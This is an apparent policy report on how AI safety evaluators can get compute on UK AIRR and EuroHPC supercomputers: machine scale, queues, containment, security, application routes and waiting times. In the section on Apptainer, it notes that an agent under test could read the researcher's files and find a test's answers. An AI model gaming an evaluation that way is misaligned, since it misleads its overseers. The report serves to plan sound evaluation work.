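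AI factories already operate on several of these systems, including LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER. Among the smaller machines, Sweden's Arrhenius reaches about 0.07 exaFLOP/s in the TOP500 test, and Bulgaria's Discoverer has the H200 server on which Kimi K2.6 runs. Two of the most important additions, Alice Recoque and LUMI-AI, are not yet in service. Alice Recoque, in France, is due in 2027. EuroHPC has selected the French company Bull to lead a €387 million contract for LUMI-AI, according to ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026).

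### How the public machines compare with commercial ones

JUPITER ranks fifth in the TOP500, but it may not be the fifth most powerful computer for AI, because owners choose whether to submit their machines and the largest commercial AI clusters are mostly missing. The list's organisers estimate that five large American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

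A short calculation shows the difference in scale. If every GPU in Isambard-AI ran all year, the machine would provide:

5,448 GPUs × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million GPU hours

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second without the shortcut. Training programs typically achieve perhaps 40% of the maximum, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so the whole machine could perform:

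5,448 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ calculations a year

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to do that many, even with no other users and no breakdowns. Using 8-bit arithmetic might nearly halve that time, but the machine would still be close to the end of its service life when training finished.

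Epoch AI also estimates the size of commercial data centres by converting their various chips into H100 equivalents. The two largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have the equivalent of 2,120,369 H100s, ITPro reported in November 2026. That is 389 times the size of Isambard-AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the power capacity of Colossus 2 alone at about 946 megawatts in September 2026.

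| Site | Size in H100s | Power | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | Under 5 MW | About 7 years |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 15.8 MW | About 20 months |
| Average of Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene | About 1.06 million | About 946 MW (Colossus 2) | About 2 weeks |

The times assume 40% efficiency everywhere, which is generous for a million processors working on one model.

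### Why the gap matters much less for testing

The size of a training run depends on the model, and a developer has to complete all of it before anyone can use the result. An evaluator starts with the finished weights and needs only enough GPUs to run them. Running one copy of Mistral Large 4 takes 16 GPUs, or 0.3% of Isambard-AI's total. The earlier example of 2,000 eight-hour agent runs would take 12,800 GPU hours, less than 0.03% of the machine's annual capacity.

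Question-and-answer tests need even less computing. *Distributed vLLM Inference*, a BriCS tutorial for Isambard-AI users, reports that four GPUs running GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, produced about 17,900 tokens a second while answering up to 512 requests at once. At that speed, 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would take just under ten minutes and about 0.6 GPU hours. The conditions were favourable because the model's weights occupy only about 70 gigabytes and the test used random text of fixed length. Larger models are slower, but testing them this way still needs only a tiny part of the machine.

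The gap affects some kinds of scrutiny. One per cent of Isambard-AI's annual capacity could train about 32 models with 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each. That allows many controlled experiments, but only on small models. A developer can also use far more runs than an evaluator can to search for rare behaviour.

Many small users can also take up a large share of a machine. If 100 research teams each ran their own copy of Mistral Large 4, they would occupy 1,600 GPUs, or 29% of Isambard-AI. Sharing copies would require far fewer GPUs, but teams that need to alter the weights would still need their own.

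### Queues and time limits

Evaluators usually want a model that is always running, so that they can query it at any time, but supercomputers do not normally work this way. BriCS's *How Isambard works* explains that users of Isambard-AI ask a program called Slurm for a number of GPUs and a length of time, then wait until that many GPUs are free. Slurm starts the job and takes the GPUs back when it ends. Zenith and the large EuroHPC machines also use Slurm.

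To test an open-weight model under these conditions, an evaluator starts the model inside a job. In the BriCS tutorial, the first job runs the model for up to four hours. The user looks up which computer Slurm has assigned to it, then submits a second job that sends questions to that computer. The model stops running when the first job ends, and the next copy may have a different address. Evaluators can write a program to handle the changing address, but software designed for a permanent one will not work without changes.

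Ordinary jobs on Isambard-AI can run for up to 24 hours. BriCS's *Job scheduling* explains that long jobs hold up other users, delay security updates and risk losing days of work if something fails. EuroHPC sites generally set limits of one to three days.

For most tests the limit is only a nuisance. A model server can restart in minutes, and it loses nothing important when it stops because the weights are on disk. Long agent tasks are harder, because an agent given 24 hours to break into a practice network would lose some of that time to loading the model if it ran in a 24-hour job. To let it finish, the evaluator would have to save the agent's record of its work and the exact state of every computer in the network, then restore them all in the next job. That job might have to wait in the queue, so the evaluator should count only the time the agent spends working.

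BriCS also sets aside a small pool of GPUs for users who need them quickly. A job there can use up to 16 GPUs for eight hours, which is enough to run Mistral Large 4 for a working day. This would suit researchers who study a model's activations by trial and error. Each GPU hour in the pool counts as 1.5 hours against a project's allocation, so an eight-hour job on 16 GPUs uses 192 GPU hours instead of 128. Each user can run only one job in the pool at a time, and BriCS forbids large batches of work there.

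The main queue on Phase 2 can handle much larger tests. Each user can have up to 256 jobs running at once and 512 running or waiting, after which Slurm rejects new ones. The 2,000 agent runs in a large test therefore can't each be a separate job, but they don't need to be, because one copy of the model can serve many agents. Phase 1 appears to have a stricter limit of 32 GPUs per project.

BriCS's *Resource Management Model* puts quick access to small amounts of computing ahead of keeping the whole machine busy, which favours an evaluator who wants 16 GPUs today. But BriCS also expects projects to spread their hours evenly, and describes using a year's allocation in one month as unfair to others. Evaluators' work is uneven, because they have the most to do when a developer releases a model. Unused hours expire when a project ends, so a team cannot save them for a model released later.

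The original plans for Isambard-AI were closer to what evaluators need. In 2024, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wanted it to feel like a commercial cloud service, which most users would reach through a web browser. They also planned to let users book GPUs with fixed start and end times. They chose Slurm at first because it was quick to set up, and intended to add Kubernetes, which can keep services running and restart them if they fail. Users can now run work through a web browser, but this and the other two methods described in BriCS's guide still go through Slurm's queue.

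### Internet access and isolated environments for agents

An evaluator may want internet access from a compute node, one of the servers that run users' jobs, to download models and software or to query a closed model through the developer's interface. Isambard-AI appears to allow this, since users in the BriCS tutorial install software from the web during a GPU job. Cambridge's instructions for Zenith include a similar step. The compute nodes of Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 have traditionally had no access to the open internet, so users have to transfer the model weights and all the software beforehand.

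A node without internet access can be an advantage when agents practise cyberattacks. On a connected machine, the evaluator has to block the agents from reaching real computers, and has only an ordinary user's permissions to do so.

Evaluators normally confine agents in containers, which package a program with everything it needs and separate it from the rest of the computer. The most common container tool is Docker, which is also the built-in option in Inspect, UK AISI's open-source program for running tests. BriCS does not allow Docker on Isambard-AI, so users have to run their containers with Apptainer, which is safer on a shared machine because it does not require administrator rights.

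Apptainer can convert and run many Docker containers, but its default settings confine an agent less strictly than Docker's. A program inside an Apptainer container can by default read the user's home directory and use the computer's network connection, so an agent could find the researcher's files, including the answers to the test. Tests that involve several computers with different users and firewalls are even harder to run, because the evaluator needs administrator rights to build a realistic network.

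McIntosh-Smith and colleagues planned to divide Isambard-AI among "tenants", groups with their own nodes, administrators and private networks. An evaluation team with its own tenancy could build test networks without endangering other users, and could keep a model running permanently on its nodes. An ordinary project with a few thousand GPU hours is unlikely to get a tenancy, because each one takes nodes away from everybody else.

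A simpler solution is to run the model on the supercomputer and the agent's test computers on a separate system that the evaluator controls. The two systems exchange only text, so the connection does not have to be fast. But the model has to accept requests from outside through the site's security barriers, so the evaluator would need the computing centre's agreement.

### Software for Arm, AMD and Intel chips

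Most AI software is built for Nvidia GPUs and x86 processors, the type made by Intel and AMD. Isambard-AI and JUPITER have Nvidia GPUs but Arm processors, which cannot run programs built for x86. According to BriCS, most ready-made containers in public collections are built for x86. Evaluators can often rebuild their own software for Arm, and much of what they rebuild for Isambard-AI should also work on JUPITER.

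Cyberattack tests are harder to convert. In many, the model must find and exploit a flaw in an x86 program. If the evaluator rebuilds the program for Arm, the attack may need different instructions, and the results may no longer be comparable with those from other laboratories. The evaluator can instead emulate an x86 processor in software, which is slow, or run that part of the test on an x86 machine.

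Zenith has the opposite combination, with x86 processors and AMD GPUs. Its guide says that code written for Nvidia GPUs in PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for AI research, "generally runs unchanged". Programs with code written specifically for Nvidia chips need more work. In autumn 2026, one common way of starting PyTorch jobs across several servers still failed, but other methods worked. This matters less to evaluators than to people who train large models, because a single Zenith server can hold most open-weight models.

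Dawn is the least familiar system for most AI researchers. PyTorch supports its GPUs, which are made by Intel, but users have to change code that refers to Nvidia hardware, and fewer specialised tools support Intel GPUs. This may be acceptable for a year-long research project. It is a bigger problem for a team that wants to test a new model within days of its release, when the software to run the model may work only on the most common GPUs.

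The older GPUs, the A100s in Leonardo and the MI250Xs in LUMI, have no built-in support for the 8-bit number format in which developers now publish many large models. Software can sometimes work around this. Otherwise the evaluator has to convert the weights to 16 bits, which doubles their size. Mistral Large 4 would then take up about 2,100 gigabytes, and its weights alone would need at least 33 GPUs on Leonardo or 17 on LUMI.

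A project on Isambard-AI can have 200 tebibytes of storage (about 220 terabytes), enough for roughly 200 copies of Mistral Large 4's weights. For a study of one billion tokens, researchers could save the activations from about 15 layers of a large 60-layer model, at 14 terabytes per layer. BriCS does not back up any of this data, so a team that wants others to be able to check its results years later has to keep the weights and records somewhere else.

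### Confidential weights on a shared machine

Evaluators who use a public supercomputer keep their secret test questions and fine-tuned models on a system shared with hundreds of other projects. A closed model's weights would be on the same shared system if a developer ever agreed to put them there.

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues list "sponsored hackers and corporate espionage" among the threats that Isambard-AI has to withstand. Users log in with a second form of identification, such as a code from a phone. The internal network can separate groups of users with labels that the users cannot see or change. According to *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, an April 2024 presentation by Williams and Alam, administrators log in by a separate route. The presentation also describes a plan to send records of activity to an off-site security centre, so that an intruder could not easily erase them. Tests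 in which friendly experts try to break in were still listed as work in progress at that time.

Security also depends heavily on how carefully users set up their own work. Every project on Isambard-AI has a public folder that members of all other projects can read, and BriCS warns users not to put sensitive data there. A job can use a single GPU, which is a quarter of a node, so two projects may share a node unless one of them requests all of it. The tutorial's example starts a model without a password and lets it accept connections from other computers. This is reasonable for a lesson with a public model, but an evaluator with a dangerous model would need to restrict access. BriCS also points out that Ray, which the tutorial uses to spread a model over several nodes, lets anyone who can connect to it run any code.

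These measures are probably enough for most research on open-weight models, as long as the team follows them. Closed models are harder to accommodate because the machine's administrators can manage its storage and cancel any user's job, so a developer that placed its weights there would have to trust them as well as the defences against outsiders. The developer would probably ask for nodes that nobody else could use, its own encrypted storage and a record of everyone who had access. A centre could provide all of this on part of a machine, as the design for separate tenants suggests, but it would have to take those GPUs out of the common queue.

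## How researchers get time on the UK machines

Time on the AIRR is free, but researchers must apply for it. UKRI runs the competitions with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which took over the programme in 2026 from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In autumn 2026 the UK government listed two routes, Gateway and Rapid Access. Both offer small awards and accept applications all year. Larger awards come from occasional calls with fixed deadlines, and the calls in the table below have all closed.

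The fifth column shows how many days each award could run one copy of a trillion-parameter model on Isambard-AI, at 384 GPU hours a day. If that is longer than the project, the team can run several copies at once. For example, a million GPU hours would keep 14 copies running for six months.

| Route | Who could apply | GPU hours | Project length | Days of one copy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
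| Gateway | Universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | 26 | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK businesses | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 52 | Open |
| Sovereign AI launch call | University and public-sector research groups | Not stated | Short | – | Closed 7 July 2025 |
| AI for Science | Universities, public research bodies, charities, companies | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | 521 to 2,604 | Closed 21 December 2025 |
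| Innovator | As for Gateway | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 130 to 391 | Closed 16 January 2026 |
| Sovereign AI start-up offer | UK start-ups | Up to 1 million | Not stated | Up to 2,604 | First round closed |
| AI open access | Universities, companies, public sector and others | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 130 to 3,646 | Closed 17 July 2026 |
| Cloud access | Small and medium-sized UK businesses | Up to £400,000 of cloud credits | Not stated | About 690 | Closed 24 July 2026 |

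The cloud figure assumes $2 per GPU hour, the price Hyperstack charged for H100s in July 2026.

### From the portal to the first job

Applicants first register on the AIRRPortal website. They can log in through their organisation or with an email address, according to DSIT and UKRI's *AIRR Portal* (2025). For Gateway, UKRI requires official work addresses and does not accept Gmail.

Applicants use the online form to describe their project and name the machine they want and the members of their team. They answer the assessment questions in a separate document. Assessors score this document, not the details in the form. Applicants also supply compliance information, and some organisations list project costs and any earlier subsidies. UKRI rejects applications that contain links to other websites, so researchers who evaluate AI models have to describe their earlier work in the application itself.

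If the application succeeds, UKRI sends an offer letter and an equality monitoring form. Once the project leader has completed the form, UKRI emails a link to the project. The team can then log in to the machine, download a model's weights and submit its first job to the queue.

### Gateway and Rapid Access

The Gateway route is mainly for people who are new to AI supercomputers or want to try out their software before applying for more time. It offers up to 10,000 GPU hours, according to UKRI's notice, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The project leader's contract with an eligible organisation must last longer than the project. The same person can apply any number of times, as long as each application is self-contained.

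One member of the UKRI and BIST team reviews each application against three criteria:

- The project fits the scope of the AIRR and uses AI in a new way.
- It has clear outputs that will benefit the team and wider research.
- It supports the government's industrial strategy, its missions or another policy priority.

The team sorts applications into three tiers and awards hours every two weeks, starting with the top tier. If there are too few hours for everyone in a tier, it chooses partly at random. In the top tier, people who have not used the AIRR before get priority. UKRI estimates that successful applicants will get access a month after applying. It does not automatically reconsider unsuccessful applicants in the next round.

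A Gateway award would cover some of the studies described earlier, such as 2,000 two-hour agent runs (3,200 GPU hours) or an exploratory study of a large model's activations (5,120 GPU hours), but not 2,000 eight-hour runs (12,800 GPU hours). A project that has used more than 90% of its hours can ask once for 50% more, which would raise its total from 10,000 to 15,000, but an evaluator cannot count on getting the extra hours when planning the test.

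On 15 October 2026 UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith on both open routes. Applicants can request the same number of GPU hours on Zenith as on Isambard-AI, although each Zenith GPU has three times as much memory. One Zenith server, with eight GPUs, could run Mistral Large 4 and would use 192 GPU hours a day, so a Gateway award would last 52 days instead of 26. Zenith may therefore be the better choice for an evaluator whose software works on AMD chips.

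UKRI's Rapid Access notice, also titled *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, offers twice as many hours as Gateway and a shorter wait. The team reviews applications weekly and aims to give successful applicants access within two weeks. It checks that the project is in scope, that the AIRR would add value and that the compliance information raises no concerns. A Rapid Access award would cover either the eight-hour runs or the training of one 7-billion-parameter model from scratch (about 14,600 GPU hours).

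However, only small and medium-sized businesses registered in the UK can apply, and the route supports early work on AI products before they go on sale. A start-up that builds software for testing models could qualify. A university group testing the same models has to use Gateway, where it gets half as many hours and waits about twice as long.

### The larger calls

Before the regular routes opened, UKRI used its *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* (2025) to invite researchers to request early access while the machines were still in testing. The first call linked to the Sovereign AI Unit, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), was also a pilot. It opened on 30 June 2025 and closed a week later. Applicants had to show that a lack of computing power, rather than a lack of expertise, was limiting their progress. They answered 17 questions, and an independent panel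 of AI researchers judged the answers.

The Innovator route followed in November 2025. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* offered about 2 million GPU hours, enough for 13 projects of the largest size or 40 of the smallest. UKRI expected applicants to have used Gateway or Rapid Access first. Others could still win an award, but UKRI would treat their first month as a trial. It would hold back most of their hours until they showed their work was feasible, for example by using 10,000 GPU hours.

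The AI for Science call opened the same month with about 8 million GPU hours available, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. Two independent experts reviewed each application. The government's notice for the same call, *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), listed charities among the eligible organisations.

In June 2026 the government opened *AI open access call* (2026), which also included the subjects the Innovator route had covered. It offered another 8 million GPU hours, this time only on Isambard-AI, or about 17% of what the machine could provide in a year if every GPU ran constantly. The hours offered are enough for 160 projects of the minimum size or five of the maximum.

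Applicants to the Innovator and open-access calls also had to review each other's proposals. Each applicant receives up to five proposals, has three to four weeks to review them and rates each from one to five stars, according to UKRI's *Additional Information* (2026). Applicants who miss the deadline have their own proposal rejected. UKRI divides reviewers into groups so that nobody can improve their ranking by marking down a competitor. It then sorts the proposals into tiers and chooses partly at random, as it does for Gateway.

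This system has two drawbacks for safety researchers. The reviewers may come from other fields, such as fusion or medicine, and not know why a test of an AI model matters. They may also work for AI developers, who could themselves apply to the open-access call. UKRI checks for obvious conflicts of interest and requires reviewers to keep proposals confidential, but an evaluator would still be wise to leave secret test questions out of the application. The random element may help an unusual proposal, but only if the reviewers have rated it highly enough.

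Two other schemes were only for companies. Sovereign AI, the government-backed fund for start-ups, offered each successful company up to a million GPU hours, according to an earlier version of its *Offer Beyond Investment*. For one week in July 2026, small and medium-sized businesses could also apply for commercial cloud credits (*Cloud access call*, 2026). The government aimed to support about 20 projects and planned a ballot if demand was too high. At $2 per GPU hour, the maximum award would buy roughly 267,000 GPU hours. An evaluator using these credits would avoid the queue for a supercomputer but would again depend on a commercial cloud company.

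### Whether a safety project can fit

None of these calls listed AI safety or the evaluation of AI models as a priority area. Some safety projects could still fit, depending on the call and how the researchers described their work.

| Call | Closest subject | How well a safety project fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Robustness, reliability and responsible AI | Well, especially if it develops a new method |
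| Rapid Access | Early development of AI products | Only if a company is building a testing or safety product |
| Sovereign AI launch call | Fundamental AI research | Possibly, for research on how models work |
| AI for Science | AI systems that make scientific discoveries | Poorly |
| Innovator | New algorithms and software tools | Well, for new testing tools |
| Sovereign AI start-up offer | Trust and assurance | Well, but only for start-ups |
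| AI open access | New algorithms and software tools, under AI for scientific discovery | Possibly |
| Cloud access | No set subject | Possibly, if a company can show a national benefit |

Gateway is the best fit for examining AI models among the routes now open to universities. Its examples include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) and algorithms that explain their decisions. A team could propose a new way to find a model's weaknesses or interpret its activations. But these examples all involve developing algorithms, so a team that only wants to run existing tests on somebody else's new model would have to explain what is new about its project.

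The Sovereign AI launch call had four priority areas: AI for biosciences, AI for materials discovery, fundamental AI research ("especially embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other physical systems), and "AI for defence and national security". The last of these most naturally means using AI for defence and national security. A study of whether a model could help an attacker break into government networks might have qualified, but the applicants would have had to persuade the panel.

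The two largest research calls favoured other sciences. AI for Science named materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology and quantum technology, plus a sixth area, AI-driven discovery, which was for new models and systems that would automate science. The open-access call defined AI-driven discovery more broadly and included new software tools, so a tool for evaluating models could perhaps have qualified. However, one of the four criteria was how well a project matched the government's scientific priorities, and such a tool would have competed against projects that matched them more directly.

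Another criterion in both calls was that applicants consider "ethical or responsible research". This concerns how researchers conduct a project, whatever its subject, so it gives an AI safety team no advantage over a fusion team.

The start-up offer came closest to naming safety as a theme. Sovereign AI listed "trust & assurance" among its focus areas, alongside next-generation models and health. Assurance usually means checking that a system works as it should, which could include testing AI models. But the offer was for companies with the potential to grow, so an academic group or a charity would not have qualified. Sovereign AI also has a scheme that contracts companies to solve problems for the government, including the safe use of AI agents, but it does not provide time on the AIRR.

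The government could reserve computing time for academic safety researchers, as it has for one cohort of research fellows. In UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*, UKRI and DSIT promised the cohort up to 6 million GPU hours over three years. That is 500,000 for each fellow, enough to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model for more than three and a half years. Fellows who need less leave more for the others. A similar arrangement for safety researchers would use about 4% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity, and they would not have to compete in every call for applications.

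### Waiting times and evaluation windows

| Route | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| Rapid Access | Up to 2 weeks after applying |
| Gateway | About 1 month after applying |
| Innovator | 31 to 56 days after the deadline |
| AI open access | At least 38 days after the deadline |
| Cloud access | 1 to 5 weeks after the deadline |

These waits are long compared with the time evaluators get before a release, which can be less than a week. Gateway's waiting time alone would take up more or less all of the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. The comparison matters only if a developer lets an outsider host a model before release, which developers rarely do.

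The wait for access delays the first results after an open-weight model is released. A university team that applied to Gateway on 29 October 2026, the day Mistral Large 4's weights came out, could have expected access around 29 November. A small company that used Rapid Access could have started by 12 November. If the university team had applied when the preview opened on 6 October, it could have begun in early November, about a week after the release, but not every developer previews a model weeks before releasing its weights.

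The larger calls are much slower because researchers also have to wait for a call to open. The Innovator route opened on 7 November 2025, according to the UK government, and UKRI's *AIRR Innovator route* set 16 February 2026 as the earliest start date. A team that applied on the first day would have waited at least 101 days. The equivalent wait for the open-access call was 81 days. A team that had an idea in August 2026, just after that call closed, had no public route to a larger award and no published date for the next call.

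Evaluators can avoid some of the delay by securing computing time before they know which model they will test. A 12-month open-access award would let a team examine several models as developers released them. The team would have to convince reviewers that its plan to test unknown future models was credible. It would also have to fit an uneven workload within the quotas UKRI sets to spread a project's use over its lifetime.

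Gateway is less suited to this approach because a project starts as soon as UKRI approves it and lasts only three months. The team can ask for a start date up to a month after applying, but cannot postpone it once they have the award. The team could apply again every three months, but would rank behind new users each time.

In the larger research calls, UKRI and the government reserved the right to pause any project, even after awarding it time, to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They promised as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. A pause could ruin a test that had to finish in a week, though it would do little harm to a year-long study.

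### What an award leaves out

AIRR awards provide computing time but no money. At $2 per GPU hour, a Gateway award is worth about $20,000 and the largest open-access award about $2.8 million. The team needs other funding to pay its researchers and engineers, and to pay for querying any closed models through an API for comparison. The cloud call offered some help from research software engineers, but it was only for companies.

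This favours groups that already have funding. A well-funded university laboratory can add a Gateway award to an existing project, but a small safety group may win computing time before it can afford staff to use it, and the hours then expire unused.

Many organisations outside universities also have to show that they are paying part of the project's costs, because the UK limits public subsidies. For feasibility studies and industrial research, the computing time can make up at most 70% of a small organisation's total project costs. If UKRI valued a Gateway award at $20,000, the organisation would have to contribute at least $8,600. For experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the limit is 45%, and the minimum contribution would be about $24,400. Salaries would often cover the contribution for a small award. Under the 70% limit, the largest open-access award would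 require a contribution of $1.2 million.

Non-profit organisations can apply through some routes. Gateway is open to organisations outside academia and industry if they meet UKRI's rules, and charities could apply to AI for Science. The Sovereign AI launch call excluded them, and the cloud call accepted them only if they were also registered companies. Only research organisations can classify their work as fundamental research, so other non-profits may have to describe an evaluation as industrial research and meet the cost-sharing rules.

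Academics who lead projects in the larger calls must be lecturers or hold an equivalent post. Most doctoral students and many postdoctoral researchers therefore can't lead these projects, although they can join one led by someone more senior. A junior researcher with a long enough contract can lead a Gateway project.

Overseas organisations cannot use the AIRR by themselves. The UK government requires every project to take place in the UK and to aim to benefit the country. The American evaluator METR would therefore need a British partner to lead the application. UKRI welcomes collaborative projects and has rules for checking international partners, so foreign researchers can presumably contribute. It is less clear whether they can log in from abroad, and a British team should ask UKRI before planning a project that depends on this.

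### How much demand there is

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports the results of the first official evaluation of the AIRR, by the consultancy London Economics. London Economics counted 414 projects at 43 universities and found that the machines had enough capacity to meet demand during the period it studied. The vast majority of users surveyed thought the benefits were worth the time and resources it took to get access. But people who failed to get time had less opportunity to answer the survey, so the survey result may understate how hard the process is.

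The consultants also warned that demand was starting to reach the machines' capacity, partly because of the start-up programme. In its first three months, Sovereign AI received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is 1.4 times what Isambard-AI could provide in a year. Some companies probably asked for more than they needed, but the government responded by doubling the hours available to start-ups.

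Neither UKRI's calls nor Salmon's article gives a rejection rate for researchers or the number of awarded hours that went unused. UKRI takes steps to limit waste. For example, it can give the Turing fellows' unused hours to other projects, and it offers Gateway and Rapid Access top-ups only to projects that have nearly used up their hours.

A second consultancy, Technopolis, estimated that demand for AI computing would grow from 33–40 billion H100 hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Salmon also reports Technopolis's estimate that national programmes meet around 15% of the UK's current demand for advanced computing. These figures are hard to reconcile. If 33 billion hours is the UK's demand, 15% would be about 5 billion hours, roughly 100 times Isambard-AI's annual maximum. The 15% may instead reflect how survey respondents divided their own use. Technopolis acknowledged that its survey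 probably overrepresented people who already used the national machines.

Competition from start-ups could make it harder for safety researchers to get computing time, even if the two groups never apply for the same awards. UKRI decides how many Gateway hours to release each fortnight based partly on how busy the machines are. If start-ups use more of Isambard-AI, fewer Gateway projects can begin, and a university team that wants to test a new model may have to apply more than once.

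## How researchers get time on the EuroHPC machines

EuroHPC has eight kinds of call for time on its supercomputers, and all accept applications year-round. Three are for companies that develop AI, one is for scientists who use AI, and four are open to researchers in any field. EuroHPC allocates only part of the machines' time, so a researcher can also apply to a country that hosts or co-owns a machine.

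### How the EU and the host countries divide the time

The EU's share of a machine's time is proportional to what the EU paid towards it (EuroHPC JU, 2021). This share, called Union access time, ranges from 35% on the smaller machines to 50% on the large ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The host country, or the group of countries that bought the machine together, allocates the rest.

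EuroHPC's Governing Board decides who may use the Union access time. The European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members sit on the board. It can give a small percentage of the time to strategic European projects or emergency work without a call for applications, but most users have to apply.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), a set of slides from that June, limits industrial AI innovation to 30% of the Union access time and AI for science to 25%. These limits do not guarantee any time to start-ups or universities. If both categories reached their limits, 45% would remain for everything else.

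The science ceiling still allows a lot of computing. LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 have about 30,200 GPUs between them, and the EU has half of their time. If EuroHPC applied the ceiling evenly, AI for science could use:

30,200 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 3,800 GPUs

If they ran all year, these GPUs would provide about 33 million GPU hours, four times what the UK offered in its open-access call of June 2026. But most are older than the GPUs in Isambard-AI, and researchers from every science compete for them.

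### The eight calls

EuroHPC awards time in GPU hours to industrial AI projects and in node hours to other projects. A GPU node on the large machines has four GPUs, so the table counts each node hour as four GPU hours. The award sizes come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a guide by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

| Call | Who can apply | GPU hours | Project length | Cut-off dates | Time to a decision |
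|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies and start-ups | 5,000 | 1 to 3 months | None | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small companies and start-ups | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | None | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies | 50,000 to 2.4 million | 3 to 12 months | 2 a month | 2 weeks after the cut-off |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Universities, research institutes, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | 80,000 to 360,000 | 6 months | 6 in 2026 | 1 month after the cut-off |
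| Benchmark | Any of these | 800 to 10,000 | 2 to 3 months | Monthly | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Development | Any of these | 3,200 to 18,000 | 6 to 12 months | Monthly | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Regular | Any of these | 80,000 to 880,000 | 12 months | 2 a year | 4 months after the cut-off |
| Extreme Scale | Any of these | 400,000 to 12 million | 12 months | 2 a year | 6 months after the cut-off |

The ranges for Benchmark, Development and Extreme Scale also cover parts of the machines without GPUs, so awards of GPU time may vary less than the table shows.

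### The industrial track

Playground is the quickest way to get time on a EuroHPC machine. A company submits a short application, and EuroHPC checks only that the company is eligible and the project technically feasible. It processes applications in order of arrival, "with no competitive selection process", according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). Running one copy of a trillion-parameter model on GPUs like those in Isambard-AI uses 384 GPU hours a day, so a Playground award would last 13 days.

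Fast Lane works in much the same way, but is for companies that have used supercomputers before. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* gives a maximum of 50,000 GPU hours over three months, on one machine. That is nearly four times the 12,800 GPU hours that 2,000 eight-hour agent runs would need. The UK's Rapid Access route offers companies less than half as much and takes up to two weeks.

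Projects that need more than 50,000 GPU hours go to Large Scale, where a panel judges their innovation and impact. Some start-ups can skip this evaluation and get priority because the European Innovation Council, which funds new technology companies, has already chosen them for an award.

All three modes are free for small AI companies, but other businesses have to pay, according to LUMI's guide to the calls. A start-up that tests AI models could get free GPU time within days. In Playground and Fast Lane, it would not have to persuade a reviewer that safety matters, because EuroHPC assesses only whether the project can run.

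It is less clear whether a non-profit evaluator could use these modes. EuroHPC JU states in its FAQ that the industrial calls are only for applicants from the industrial sector. But the EU's usual definition of a small company covers any organisation engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form, so a non-profit that sells evaluations might qualify, while one that relies on donations probably would not.

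### The science track

Most university safety groups would look first at EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). It is open to all scientific users and the public sector, and to companies only if they take part in EU-funded research. The cut-off dates in 2026 were 27 February, 30 April, 30 June, 1 September, 30 October and 11 December.

Applicants describe their project and work plan, and technical staff check that the project can run on the chosen machine. Other experts then score it on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of its implementation. Successful teams get access within a month of the cut-off date. Their first job may start slightly later because they still have to install their software and wait in the machine's queue.

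A team that applies on a cut-off date waits up to a month, but one that has just missed a cut-off can wait about three months, because the cut-offs are up to 63 days apart.

The minimum award of 80,000 GPU hours is eight times what a British university can get through Gateway. *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, a web page by a member of one successful team, describes an award of 60,000 node hours on MeluXina in Luxembourg, or about 240,000 GPU hours. The team member valued it at about $300,000.

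Applicants who pass EuroHPC's evaluation get time in the order in which they applied. In an earlier version of the call, a project needed at least 3 out of 5 on each criterion and 10 out of 15 overall, and EuroHPC then awarded time until it ran out (EuroHPC JU, 2024). If the pass marks are still similar, this system suits safety researchers better than the larger British calls, because their projects only have to pass and don't have to outrank a fusion project on how well they match government priorities.

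However, applying early can matter a great deal. In 2024 Stylianou, of Cyprus's EuroHPC competence centre, listed the time on offer at each cut-off. LUMI and Leonardo each had enough for 10 standard awards, and MareNostrum 5 had enough for four. Three smaller machines (Vega, Karolina and MeluXina) had enough for only one award each, so the first applicant to pass would have taken all the time available on that machine. Projects that already have EU research funding get priority and skip the evaluation, so a safety group in such a project could move ahead of other applicants.

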